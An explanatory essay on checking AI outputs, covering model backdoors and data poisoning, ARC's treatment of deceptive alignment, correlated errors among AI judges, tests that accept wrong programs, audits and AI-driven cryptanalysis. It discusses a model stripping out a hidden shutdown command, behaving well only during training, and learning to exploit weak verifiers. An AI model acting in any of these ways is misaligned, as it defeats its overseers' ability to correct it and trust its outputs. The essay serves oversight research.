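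Aaronson mentions another benign use, in which developers hide a shutdown command so well that the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. But the model may still be able to remove the command without finding it, either by wrapping itself in code that blocks anything resembling such a command or by training a successor without one. Aaronson poses the open problem of defining a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up capabilities useful to it.

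### Backdoors from poisoned data

An outsider who can't control training may still be able to plant a backdoor by slipping false examples into the training data. Kaneko argued in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that such backdoors lack cryptographic protection when the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples.

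The model has to learn the attacker's rule from labeled examples. If 10,000 examples are enough, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the model only through the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the trigger depended on a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance.

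The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, though, and someone who doesn't know a backdoor exists will have none. Kaneko says such examples usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack. The theorem also excludes trainers who choose the random numbers or set the weights directly, which is how the cryptographic backdoors work. It therefore protects a producer from its data suppliers more than it protects a verifier from the producer.

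### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Alam and Saalmann compare another defense to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for a few secret pairs of numbers, and a user wants to add 17 and 25. The user picks a random number, say 40, adds it to 17, subtracts it from 25, and asks for 57 + (−15), which is also 42. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common answer. The calculator's maker can't target the original question, because the calculator never receives it.

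This works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser, Vafa and two colleagues extended the method in 2024 to data that nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows whether questions in ordinary language have enough structure for the method to work.

A cruder method runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote on the outputs. This can defeat a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input, but a producer that knows how much noise to expect can plan a backdoor that uses larger changes.

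### Watching the secret form

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies backdoors because a model might acquire a similar flaw without anyone planting it. The model could behave well throughout training, then badly when it finds signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as the dishonest producer. This is a worst-case assumption, since ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything.

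ARC's researchers analyzed a game in which a defender receives either an ordinary model with a random input or a backdoored model with the input that triggers it, and has to say which. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the share of inputs on which the two models differ is less than roughly one divided by the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on samples of the given model's behavior, and answers that the given model is backdoored if most of them disagree with it about the input. ARC doubts that this would work on a deceptive model, because the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

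Under strong cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model so well that no defender with limited computing power can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. But a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that it may be productive to watch during training for when the backdoor appears. An observer might then learn the secret as it forms, instead of having to extract it from the finished weights.

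ARC has since built its research plan around this idea. It hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights and use this record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure in tests. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. For some simple networks with random weights, ARC already has methods that estimate average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Its work on trained networks is much less advanced. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

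Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes two bets behind the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

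The plan also requires the producer to let someone watch. In the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, the trainer chooses the key while drawing the random numbers for the first layer, before training on any data, so an observer who arrives after that step misses the choice.

### Aaronson's digest

A complete record of training would be far longer than the model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope for a single explanation about as large as the model, with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether such a compact explanation is always possible. In Aaronson's statement of the problem, x is the training data and all the random choices, and f(x) is the finished model. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x), even though f(x) determines them. Neyman asks whether someone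 who has x can always efficiently compute a digest, about as long as the model, from which those facts are still easy to compute.

Aaronson found a possible counterexample in RSA. In an example with small numbers, N is 33 and the exponent 47 stands for the training record. The finished model is 5^47 mod 33, and one fact about it is the value of 2^47 mod 33.

Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can compute φ = 2 × 10 = 20. Both 5^20 and 2^20 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so multiples of 20 in the exponent make no difference. Since 47 = 2 × 20 + 7, the exponent 7 can replace 47:

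- 5^47 mod 33 = 5^7 mod 33 = 14
- 2^47 mod 33 = 2^7 mod 33 = 29

The digest is 7. It works equally well for any other base that shares no factor with 33.

The model, 14, does determine the second answer. The powers of 5 modulo 33 repeat every ten steps, and only exponents ending in 7 give 14. Raising 2 to any of those exponents gives 29 modulo 33. With numbers this small, anyone can find the answer by listing the powers, but no efficient method is known for a large N.

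If p and q each had 1,024 bits, the exponent in Aaronson's example would have about a million bits and the digest only about 2,048. But reducing the exponent requires φ, and anyone who knows φ can factor N. So an observer could record the whole training process and still be unable to compute the digest without the trapdoor.

Aaronson calls this only a potential counterexample. It relies on the unproven hardness of factoring, and nobody has shown that no other digest would work for an observer who can't factor N. A large quantum computer could compute the digest. Even a genuine counterexample wouldn't rule out watching the training, because an observer who kept all million bits could compute 2^47, or any other power, directly. It would show that some records can't be shortened efficiently without a secret. Nobody knows whether the training of a real neural network ever produces such a record.

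## Why probabilistic checks can fail where exact ones do not

An RSA signature either verifies or it doesn't, whereas most practical checks on AI outputs give a verdict that is only probably right. The comparison with RSA doesn't necessarily break down here, because RSA depends on a probabilistic check too. Whoever makes a key needs p and q to be prime, and the usual test for that can be wrong.

### The test behind RSA keys

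Miller–Rabin is one of the most widely used primality tests. To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd. It picks a random base a, computes a^d mod n, and then squares the result e − 1 times. If n is prime, either the first value is 1 or one of the values is n − 1. Any other outcome proves that n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers.

For n = 33, n − 1 is 2⁵, so d is 1 and e is 5. Base 2 gives the values 2, 4, 16, 25 and 31. The first isn't 1 and none is 32, so 33 is composite. The test shows this without finding a factor. Of the 32 possible bases, only 1 and 32 fail to show that 33 is composite.

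For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail in this way. The chance that a composite survives 40 rounds with fresh random bases is therefore at most (1/4)^40, or 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) notes that exact tests also exist, but they tend to be slow and people rarely use them.

When a probabilistic check has a tiny theoretical chance of error, a hardware fault is more likely to make it fail than chance is. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated that analyses that ignore hardware errors can understate the failure rate of such checks by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

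A probabilistic primality test becomes unreliable when a dishonest party picks the number and the software doesn't allow for that. Some messaging programs receive their primes from a server. *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) distinguishes the average error, over composites drawn at random, from the worst-case error, for the composite most likely to pass. Random composites usually fail after very few rounds, so the widely used library OpenSSL ran fewer rounds on larger numbers. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that passed its default test with probability 1/16, although the documented probability was below 2⁻⁸⁰.

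Another library, GNU GMP, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. The team built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed the recommended 15 rounds. Several other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list, and some composites passed their tests no matter how many rounds the libraries ran.

The remedy is to run enough rounds with bases that the other party can't predict. *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* describes a test that is right with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ for every input, including those chosen to fool it. It is also 17% faster than OpenSSL's default test on random odd 1,024-bit numbers.

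### Four sources of error

A verifier can therefore rely on a random check if it controls the randomness. Many checks on AI outputs can fail for other reasons, and repeating them doesn't always help.

| Source of error | Example | What more checking does |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own coins | Random bases in a primality test | Shrinks the error exponentially |
| A limited sample | No failures in 3,000 trials | Shrinks the uncertainty in proportion to the number of trials |
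| A judge's mistakes | A wrong proof that looks convincing | Helps only if the next judge has different blind spots |
| Selection | A producer submits only outputs that pass | Generating more candidates turns up more of the verifier's mistakes |

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system with that rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

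The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. An ARC researcher doubts this for AI models because training has optimized a model's weights to look good to its examiners, and possibly to fool them. The researcher is willing to use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, since nothing has optimized the world in that way, but not to assume that a model which did well on 100 random inputs does well on average.

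### When judges share a blind spot

People often deal with an unreliable judge by asking several. Gunn and colleagues used police line-ups to show how this can fail. In their model, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are badly run, for instance because the suspect stands out, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

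Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 94%, but if thirteen do, it is only about 52%. Thirteen witnesses will rarely all pick even a guilty suspect from a fair line-up, so their agreement is mostly evidence that the line-up was unfair.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) measured how much AI judges share their mistakes. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

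Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they all err on the same items. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to less than 2.6 independent votes.

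Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, about 9%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these pairs are ambiguous, and the human majority may not always be right. But the result was about the same, 2.0 effective votes, when the models chose the better of two replies on a test with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimates that ten people would have provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence pairs, so the models' mistakes overlapped more than people's do.

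Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. Models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better judges may not be more independent.

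Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models, which grade work faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing work from one type to the other gained little. The study couldn't determine whether the shared errors came from shared training, overly literal reading, disagreement among the human graders or something else.

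A single judge can also make the same mistake on many answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a training method that generates a group of answers to the same question and has a verifier score them. The verifier's errors within a group were correlated, perhaps partly because some questions are harder than others. Adding verifiers to the vote doesn't solve this problem, because the correlation is between one verifier's verdicts on different answers.

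### Combining weak verifiers

These results might suggest that combining judges is pointless, but one of the more successful attempts improved accuracy a great deal. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 freely available models to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over four sets of questions, the results were:

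| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver, their weighted combination | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose two verifiers label answers right or wrong, and they are equally accurate, do better than chance, and make unrelated errors. If they agree 82% of the time, each must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But two copies of a verifier that is right 70% of the time would always agree, so the same calculation would give them an accuracy of 100%.

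Weaver's basic model assumes that its verifiers' errors are unrelated, but the gains tailed off as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble on a set of competition problems for which few of the 100 answers were right.

Kohli also tried weighting, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent ones. One likely reason for the difference from Weaver's result is that Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, with error rates of 28% to 36%, so there was little to gain by favoring the best. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

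Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed data that the Weaver team had released, including verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of the verdict from one call, raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra calls changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

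The same procedure helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine calls instead of one, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. This raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. Voting amplifies the majority's verdict, so it helps when most judges reject a wrong answer and does harm when most accept it. According to Iyengar, extra votes make accepted answers less reliable exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones.

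The Weaver score did well on MATH-500 but poorly on GPQA, where it found the right answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a harder selection from GPQA, with a different version of Llama writing the answers. A combination of verifiers that works in one setting therefore needs to be tested again in another.

Evidence from outside language models can help more than another model's opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for such evidence and argues that it helps mainly in the few cases where one vote decides the outcome. It cites an earlier system that called an exact logic checker whenever five models split three to two. Kohli's figures partly support this, since about 251 of the panel's 280 errors occurred when the judges disagreed. But a system that seeks outside evidence only after a disagreement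 would miss the 29 unanimous errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses such errors by estimating when a panel's agreement is unreliable and checking the affected claims against sources.

### How a good verifier can accept mostly wrong answers

A verifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the answers it accepts if right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are right, it accepts all 200 and 8 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1 of the 1,000 is right, it accepts that one and about 10 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

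Now suppose the problem is harder and only 0.1% of candidates are right. Out of 100,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. The verifier's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more wrong answers that it could accept by mistake.

If a share p of candidates is right and the verifier accepts a share f of wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

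p / (p + f(1 − p))

An exact check never accepts a wrong answer, so every answer it accepts is right, however rare right answers are. Anyone can therefore safely accept the factors of a large number from a producer that guessed a billion times.

With an imperfect check, generating more candidates doesn't solve the problem. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. In the harder case, it gives these results:

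| Candidates | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

A system with few candidates seldom has anything to submit, while one with many almost certainly has a right answer among them but usually submits a wrong one.

A second verifier that also accepts 1% of wrong answers would reject all but about 10 of the 999 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. An answer that passed both would then be right about 91% of the time. If the second verifier made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept all 999, and the figure would stay at 9%.

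Voting without a verifier has a similar limit. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, given enough tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% of them correctly at least once, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that more samples make it clearer which answer is most common, but the vote succeeds only if that answer is right.

### When the producer looks for the verifier's mistakes

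The wrong answers considered so far passed by accident. A dishonest producer that can run the verifier in private may instead try wrong answers until one passes. If 1% of wrong answers pass, this takes about 100 tries on average, and 300 tries give a 95% chance of success. Such a producer submits only wrong answers, so none of its accepted answers are right, compared with 96% when errors are accidental.

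The protection a 1% error rate gives depends on whether the errors are random or fixed. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 1%, using random bits drawn after the producer submits, the producer can't learn whether an answer will pass by testing it privately. Three independent rounds then reduce a wrong answer's chance of passing to one in a million. But if the verifier always accepts a particular 1% of wrong answers, repeating the check gives the same verdict every time. This verifier has an average error of 1% but a soundness error of 100%, because soundness error is measured on the false claim most likely to pass.

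Albrecht and colleagues searched for numbers that each library's primality test would misclassify. Numerical tolerances similarly let a producer choose among all the outputs within the limit. One defense is to restrict how often outsiders can run the verifier, as Google does by banning automated bulk checks with its watermark detector.

Training can become a search for a verifier's weaknesses even if nobody intends it. Rewarding a model whenever its output passes strengthens any habit that gets past the verifier, including bad ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) warns that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit those weaknesses rather than solve the tasks.

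### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests are the most common imperfect verifiers. They usually involve no chance, since running the same test on the same program normally gives the same result. They can miss bugs because they try only some of the possible inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues studied how this affects a model that keeps writing programs until one passes. They used two collections of simple programming tasks, each with a standard set of tests and a much larger hidden set. They accepted a program if it passed the standard tests, then used the hidden tests to check whether it was correct. The models wrote at least 200 programs per task for one collection and 50 for the other.

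One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of tries would have let those models match GPT-4o. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of tries. Easy tasks get a right answer within the first few attempts, which leaves tasks where right answers are rare and a wrong program is more likely to pass before a right one does.

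This matters most when mistakes do a lot of harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting accepted programs is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are right. At that ratio, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing cost nothing. At higher ratios, it could be better not to try at all.

Iyengar later measured a different rate, the share of all wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models on one of the collections, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though a larger share of them pass the tests. Suppose a strong model writes correct programs 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong ones pass. About 3% of its accepted programs would then be wrong. For a weak model that is correct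 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, the figure would be about 12%.

The same thing happens with coding agents, which repair large real programs. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, contains 500 problems reported by users of such programs. It accepts an agent's repair, or patch, if the patch passes certain tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on the accepted patches of three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches were wrong, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. The real share may be higher, because the developers' tests are incomplete too.

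The software around the tests can also be at fault. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test results had missed many of them. Fixing the program changed the records for more than half the problems in both versions of the benchmark it examined. The fix also showed that 79 patches counted as successes in SWE-bench Verified, and 64 in a smaller version, were wrong.

Agents increasingly rely on tests that AI models write. Developers often judge such tests by whether they fail on the faulty program and pass after a known good repair. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests that meet this standard can still accept wrong patches or reject right ones. Its benchmark therefore also runs the tests on 82,579 other patches from coding agents across 619 tasks. Training a model on test suites that did well by this measure improved its repairs on three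 benchmarks.

Stricter tests can also reject correct outputs. Iyengar studied an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench problems with a single attempt. When a language model screened the agent's patches and rejected any it rated more likely wrong than right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the screening threw out good patches and the agent had no second attempt. Screening became useful when the agent had several attempts.

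### Audits and penalties

An imperfect check may still be good enough. In the harder example, the verifier reduced 100,000 candidates to 1,099 and kept all 100 correct ones. If the candidates are possible drugs and a laboratory can test each one properly, this saves about 99% of the laboratory's work. About 91% of the drugs it tests will still fail, but each failure wastes only one experiment.

Imperfect checks can also be enough to deter cheating. Anchuri and colleagues defend their random-path check partly on these grounds, arguing that it suits audits, services that answer many queries, and providers that face penalties if caught. Suppose a provider can save one cent per query by secretly running a smaller model. An auditor checks one query in 1,000 and always recognizes the smaller model. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty is more than $10 for each case the auditor finds.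 A provider that cheated on 10,000 queries would save $100 and have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection.

The argument holds only if the gain from each act of cheating is small. If one false answer is worth a million dollars to the producer, the same rate of audits requires a penalty of more than a billion, which few companies could pay. A penalty also comes too late if the answer has already caused irreversible harm. It can encourage an operator to be careful, but it won't prevent a mistake that the operator doesn't know how to avoid.

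The auditor also needs to recognize honest work. If it relied on a judge that accepts 93% of right answers, as a single call did on MATH-500, it would penalize honest producers for 7% of their right answers. It would have to compare error rates over many answers, as with planted questions, instead of penalizing each rejected answer.

Deterrence also depends on what kinds of cheating the audit can detect. Frequent audits make up for a check that sometimes fails to catch a producer substituting one model for another. But the probability of detecting a false answer that every judge believes is zero, so neither more audits nor a larger penalty will deter the producer from giving one.

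## What happens if the producer can solve the hard problem

Anyone can verify an RSA signature exactly, but the signature identifies its author only while nobody else can factor N. A producer that can factor N can work out the private key, answer any challenge and sign any message in the owner's name. The verifier's check still passes, so the verifier gets no warning that someone has broken the scheme.

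Cryptographers mostly judge how hard a problem is by how long capable people have tried and failed to solve it. That is good evidence when the likely attackers know no more than those people do. It is weaker when the producer is an AI system that is good at breaking codes, because the producer has a reason to cheat and may have a method that nobody else knows.

This has already happened to HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years as a candidate for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. According to Anthropic, the attack halves the effective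 key size. For the smallest test version, recovering a secret key now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. A producer that wanted to forge signatures could have kept the same discovery secret.

### What each scheme assumes

How much a verifier should worry depends on the kind of soundness its scheme has.

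| Scheme | Soundness | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, other exact certificates and Lean proofs | Holds against any producer | The checker works correctly |
| Freivalds' check, sum-check and the graph test, with a live verifier | Statistical | The producer can't predict the verifier's random choices |
| Spot checks in the statistical protocols of Chen and colleagues | Statistical | The computation is robust |
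| Planted questions | Statistical only if they look exactly like real ones | The producer can't recognize them |
| RSA signatures | Computational | Taking e-th roots modulo N is hard |
| Lamport's signatures | Computational | The function f is one-way |
| Sable and FlashProve | Computational | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and the hash behaves like a random function |
| Proofs with KZG commitments | Computational | Certain problems about elliptic curves are hard, and nobody kept the setup secret |
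| The squaring test of a quantum computer | Computational | Classical computers can't factor N |
| Mahadev's protocol | Computational | Quantum computers can't solve learning with errors |

No better design could make the short proofs in this table safe against an unlimited producer. Sable's model has about 32 billion weights of roughly 8 bits each, or 256 billion bits in total. If the commitment is a 256-bit hash, an enormous number of different models must share each possible value. The scheme is secure only because another model with the same hash is hard to find, and an unlimited producer could find one and switch to it.

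The computational entries would not all fail together. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a theorem that secure signatures exist if any one-way function does, so secure signatures could still exist even if someone found a fast way to factor. Russell Impagliazzo used the name Minicrypt for a hypothetical world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. People there could still sign messages and make commitments but couldn't have a trapdoor function like RSA.

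The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or the real world turns out to be Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Standards bodies are still comparing candidate schemes, and they can drop a weak one before anyone depends on it.

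Breaking a scheme years later also does less harm if it was used to check outputs than if it was used to keep secrets. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and decrypt it in ten years. But a producer has to forge a proof before the verifier accepts it, so if someone breaks the scheme in 2036, the verifier has no reason to doubt a proof it accepted in 2026. Old signatures are less safe, because a forger could create a new one and backdate it. A verifier can guard against this by keeping a dated record that nobody can alter.

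### AI results against RSA

The public factoring record rose again soon after Eric Lu factored RSA-260. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the researcher, Stephen Weis, had Claude adapt existing factoring software, and the run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. The advance came from engineering rather than new mathematics. *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (Hittmeir, 2026) still describes the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990, as the fastest known practical method for large numbers.

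The usual formula for the sieve's running time gives a rough estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number. A million of the same processors would need about a million years.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results against 1,024-bit RSA, an older key size. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian news report on the company's two papers.

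The first paper is about forging a signature without factoring N. The attacker needs access to a device that signs values of the attacker's choice. Multiplying old answers gives new ones, as when the answer to 5 gave an answer to 25, and a more elaborate method can produce a signature for a value the device never signed. Antoine Joux, David Naccache and Emmanuel Thomé showed in 2007 that this access can make e-th roots easier to find than factors. Another team attacked a 1,024-bit key this way in September 2026, using 1,380 years of processor time over five months. Two DeepMind agents repeated the attack in under four days with 391 years of processor time. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and no person debugged the code by hand.

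Most of the saving came from better code. The attack takes about 4 billion requests to the signing device, which the agents simulated in software. It doesn't reveal the private key, and it doesn't work if the device hashes each message itself, as practical signature schemes already do. But it still takes over a thousand times less computation than factoring the same key, which would take 500,000 to a million years of processor time. A signature scheme whose owner signs whatever strangers send can therefore fail even if factoring stays hard.

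The second paper describes a way to factor many 1,024-bit keys with less effort per key. An attacker would first do shared preparation, which takes about as much effort as breaking one key. Each further key would then take about a thirtieth as much. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method.

Neither result makes it practical to break 2,048-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, says they remain secure. The sieve formula supports this, since going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion, and a thirtyfold saving makes little difference to that.

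Later that month, Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from a few people that an AI lab could break 2,048-bit RSA. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) notes that no lab had confirmed this and experts were skeptical. When the NSA and two other US bodies issued their warning on December 2, they said the AI companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. However, Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) cites press reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. If so, outsiders can't yet judge which assumptions those findings weaken.

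### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption theorists had relied on for a quarter of a century. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made up of many conditions, each on three variables, can be true. The variables in a formula with n variables can be set to true or false in 2ⁿ ways. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas.

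OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

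An algorithm can refute the hypothesis and still be too slow to use. One that took 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, would refute it, but would still need about 2¹⁰² steps, or five million trillion trillion, for 1,024 variables. Many theoretical results have the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem has no much faster algorithm". After a refutation, those problems might still be hard, but the results would no longer give a reason to think so.

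RSA never depended on the exponential time hypothesis. Factoring methods that run faster than exponential time have been known for decades, and people choose RSA key sizes to account for them. No one has shown how to turn 3-SAT into factoring, so factoring could have been easy even if the hypothesis were true. An attacker can turn factoring into 3-SAT by writing the multiplication as a formula whose solution gives the factors. But the formula has more variables than the number being factored has bits, while the exponent in the number field sieve's running time grows only a little faster than the cube root of the number of bits. An algorithm that barely beats exponential time on the formula would therefore be far slower than the sieve.

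P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The hypothesis about P and NP matters more to cryptography, because one-way functions couldn't exist if P equaled NP. Suppose an attacker wants an input x for which f(x) = y. The attacker can ask whether any such x begins with 0. An x that does would be a certificate for "yes", so the question belongs to NP, and if P equaled NP a computer could answer it quickly. The attacker then asks about the second bit, and so on, until they know all of x.

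A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026. The same argument applies to every computational entry in the table, so nobody can yet prove any of them secure without an assumption. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because the hard cases might be too rare or too difficult to generate to be useful for cryptography.

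### Quantum computers and the replacements for RSA

In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors in polynomial time, so RSA fails against a producer with a large enough quantum computer. In 2025, Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* estimated that a machine with one million error-prone qubits could break a 2,048-bit key in a week. The company's 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits. In February 2026, Iceberg Quantum proposed a design that would need fewer than 100,000 because it corrects errors more efficiently. When Google published its 2025 estimate, machines with suitable error rates had only about 100 to 1,000 qubits.

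NIST has standardized replacements that are meant to withstand such machines. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, describes three:

- ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key. Most web servers and browsers already support it.
- ML-DSA produces digital signatures, and some systems have begun to use it to sign software.
- FN-DSA also produces signatures, but its security depends on a different lattice problem.

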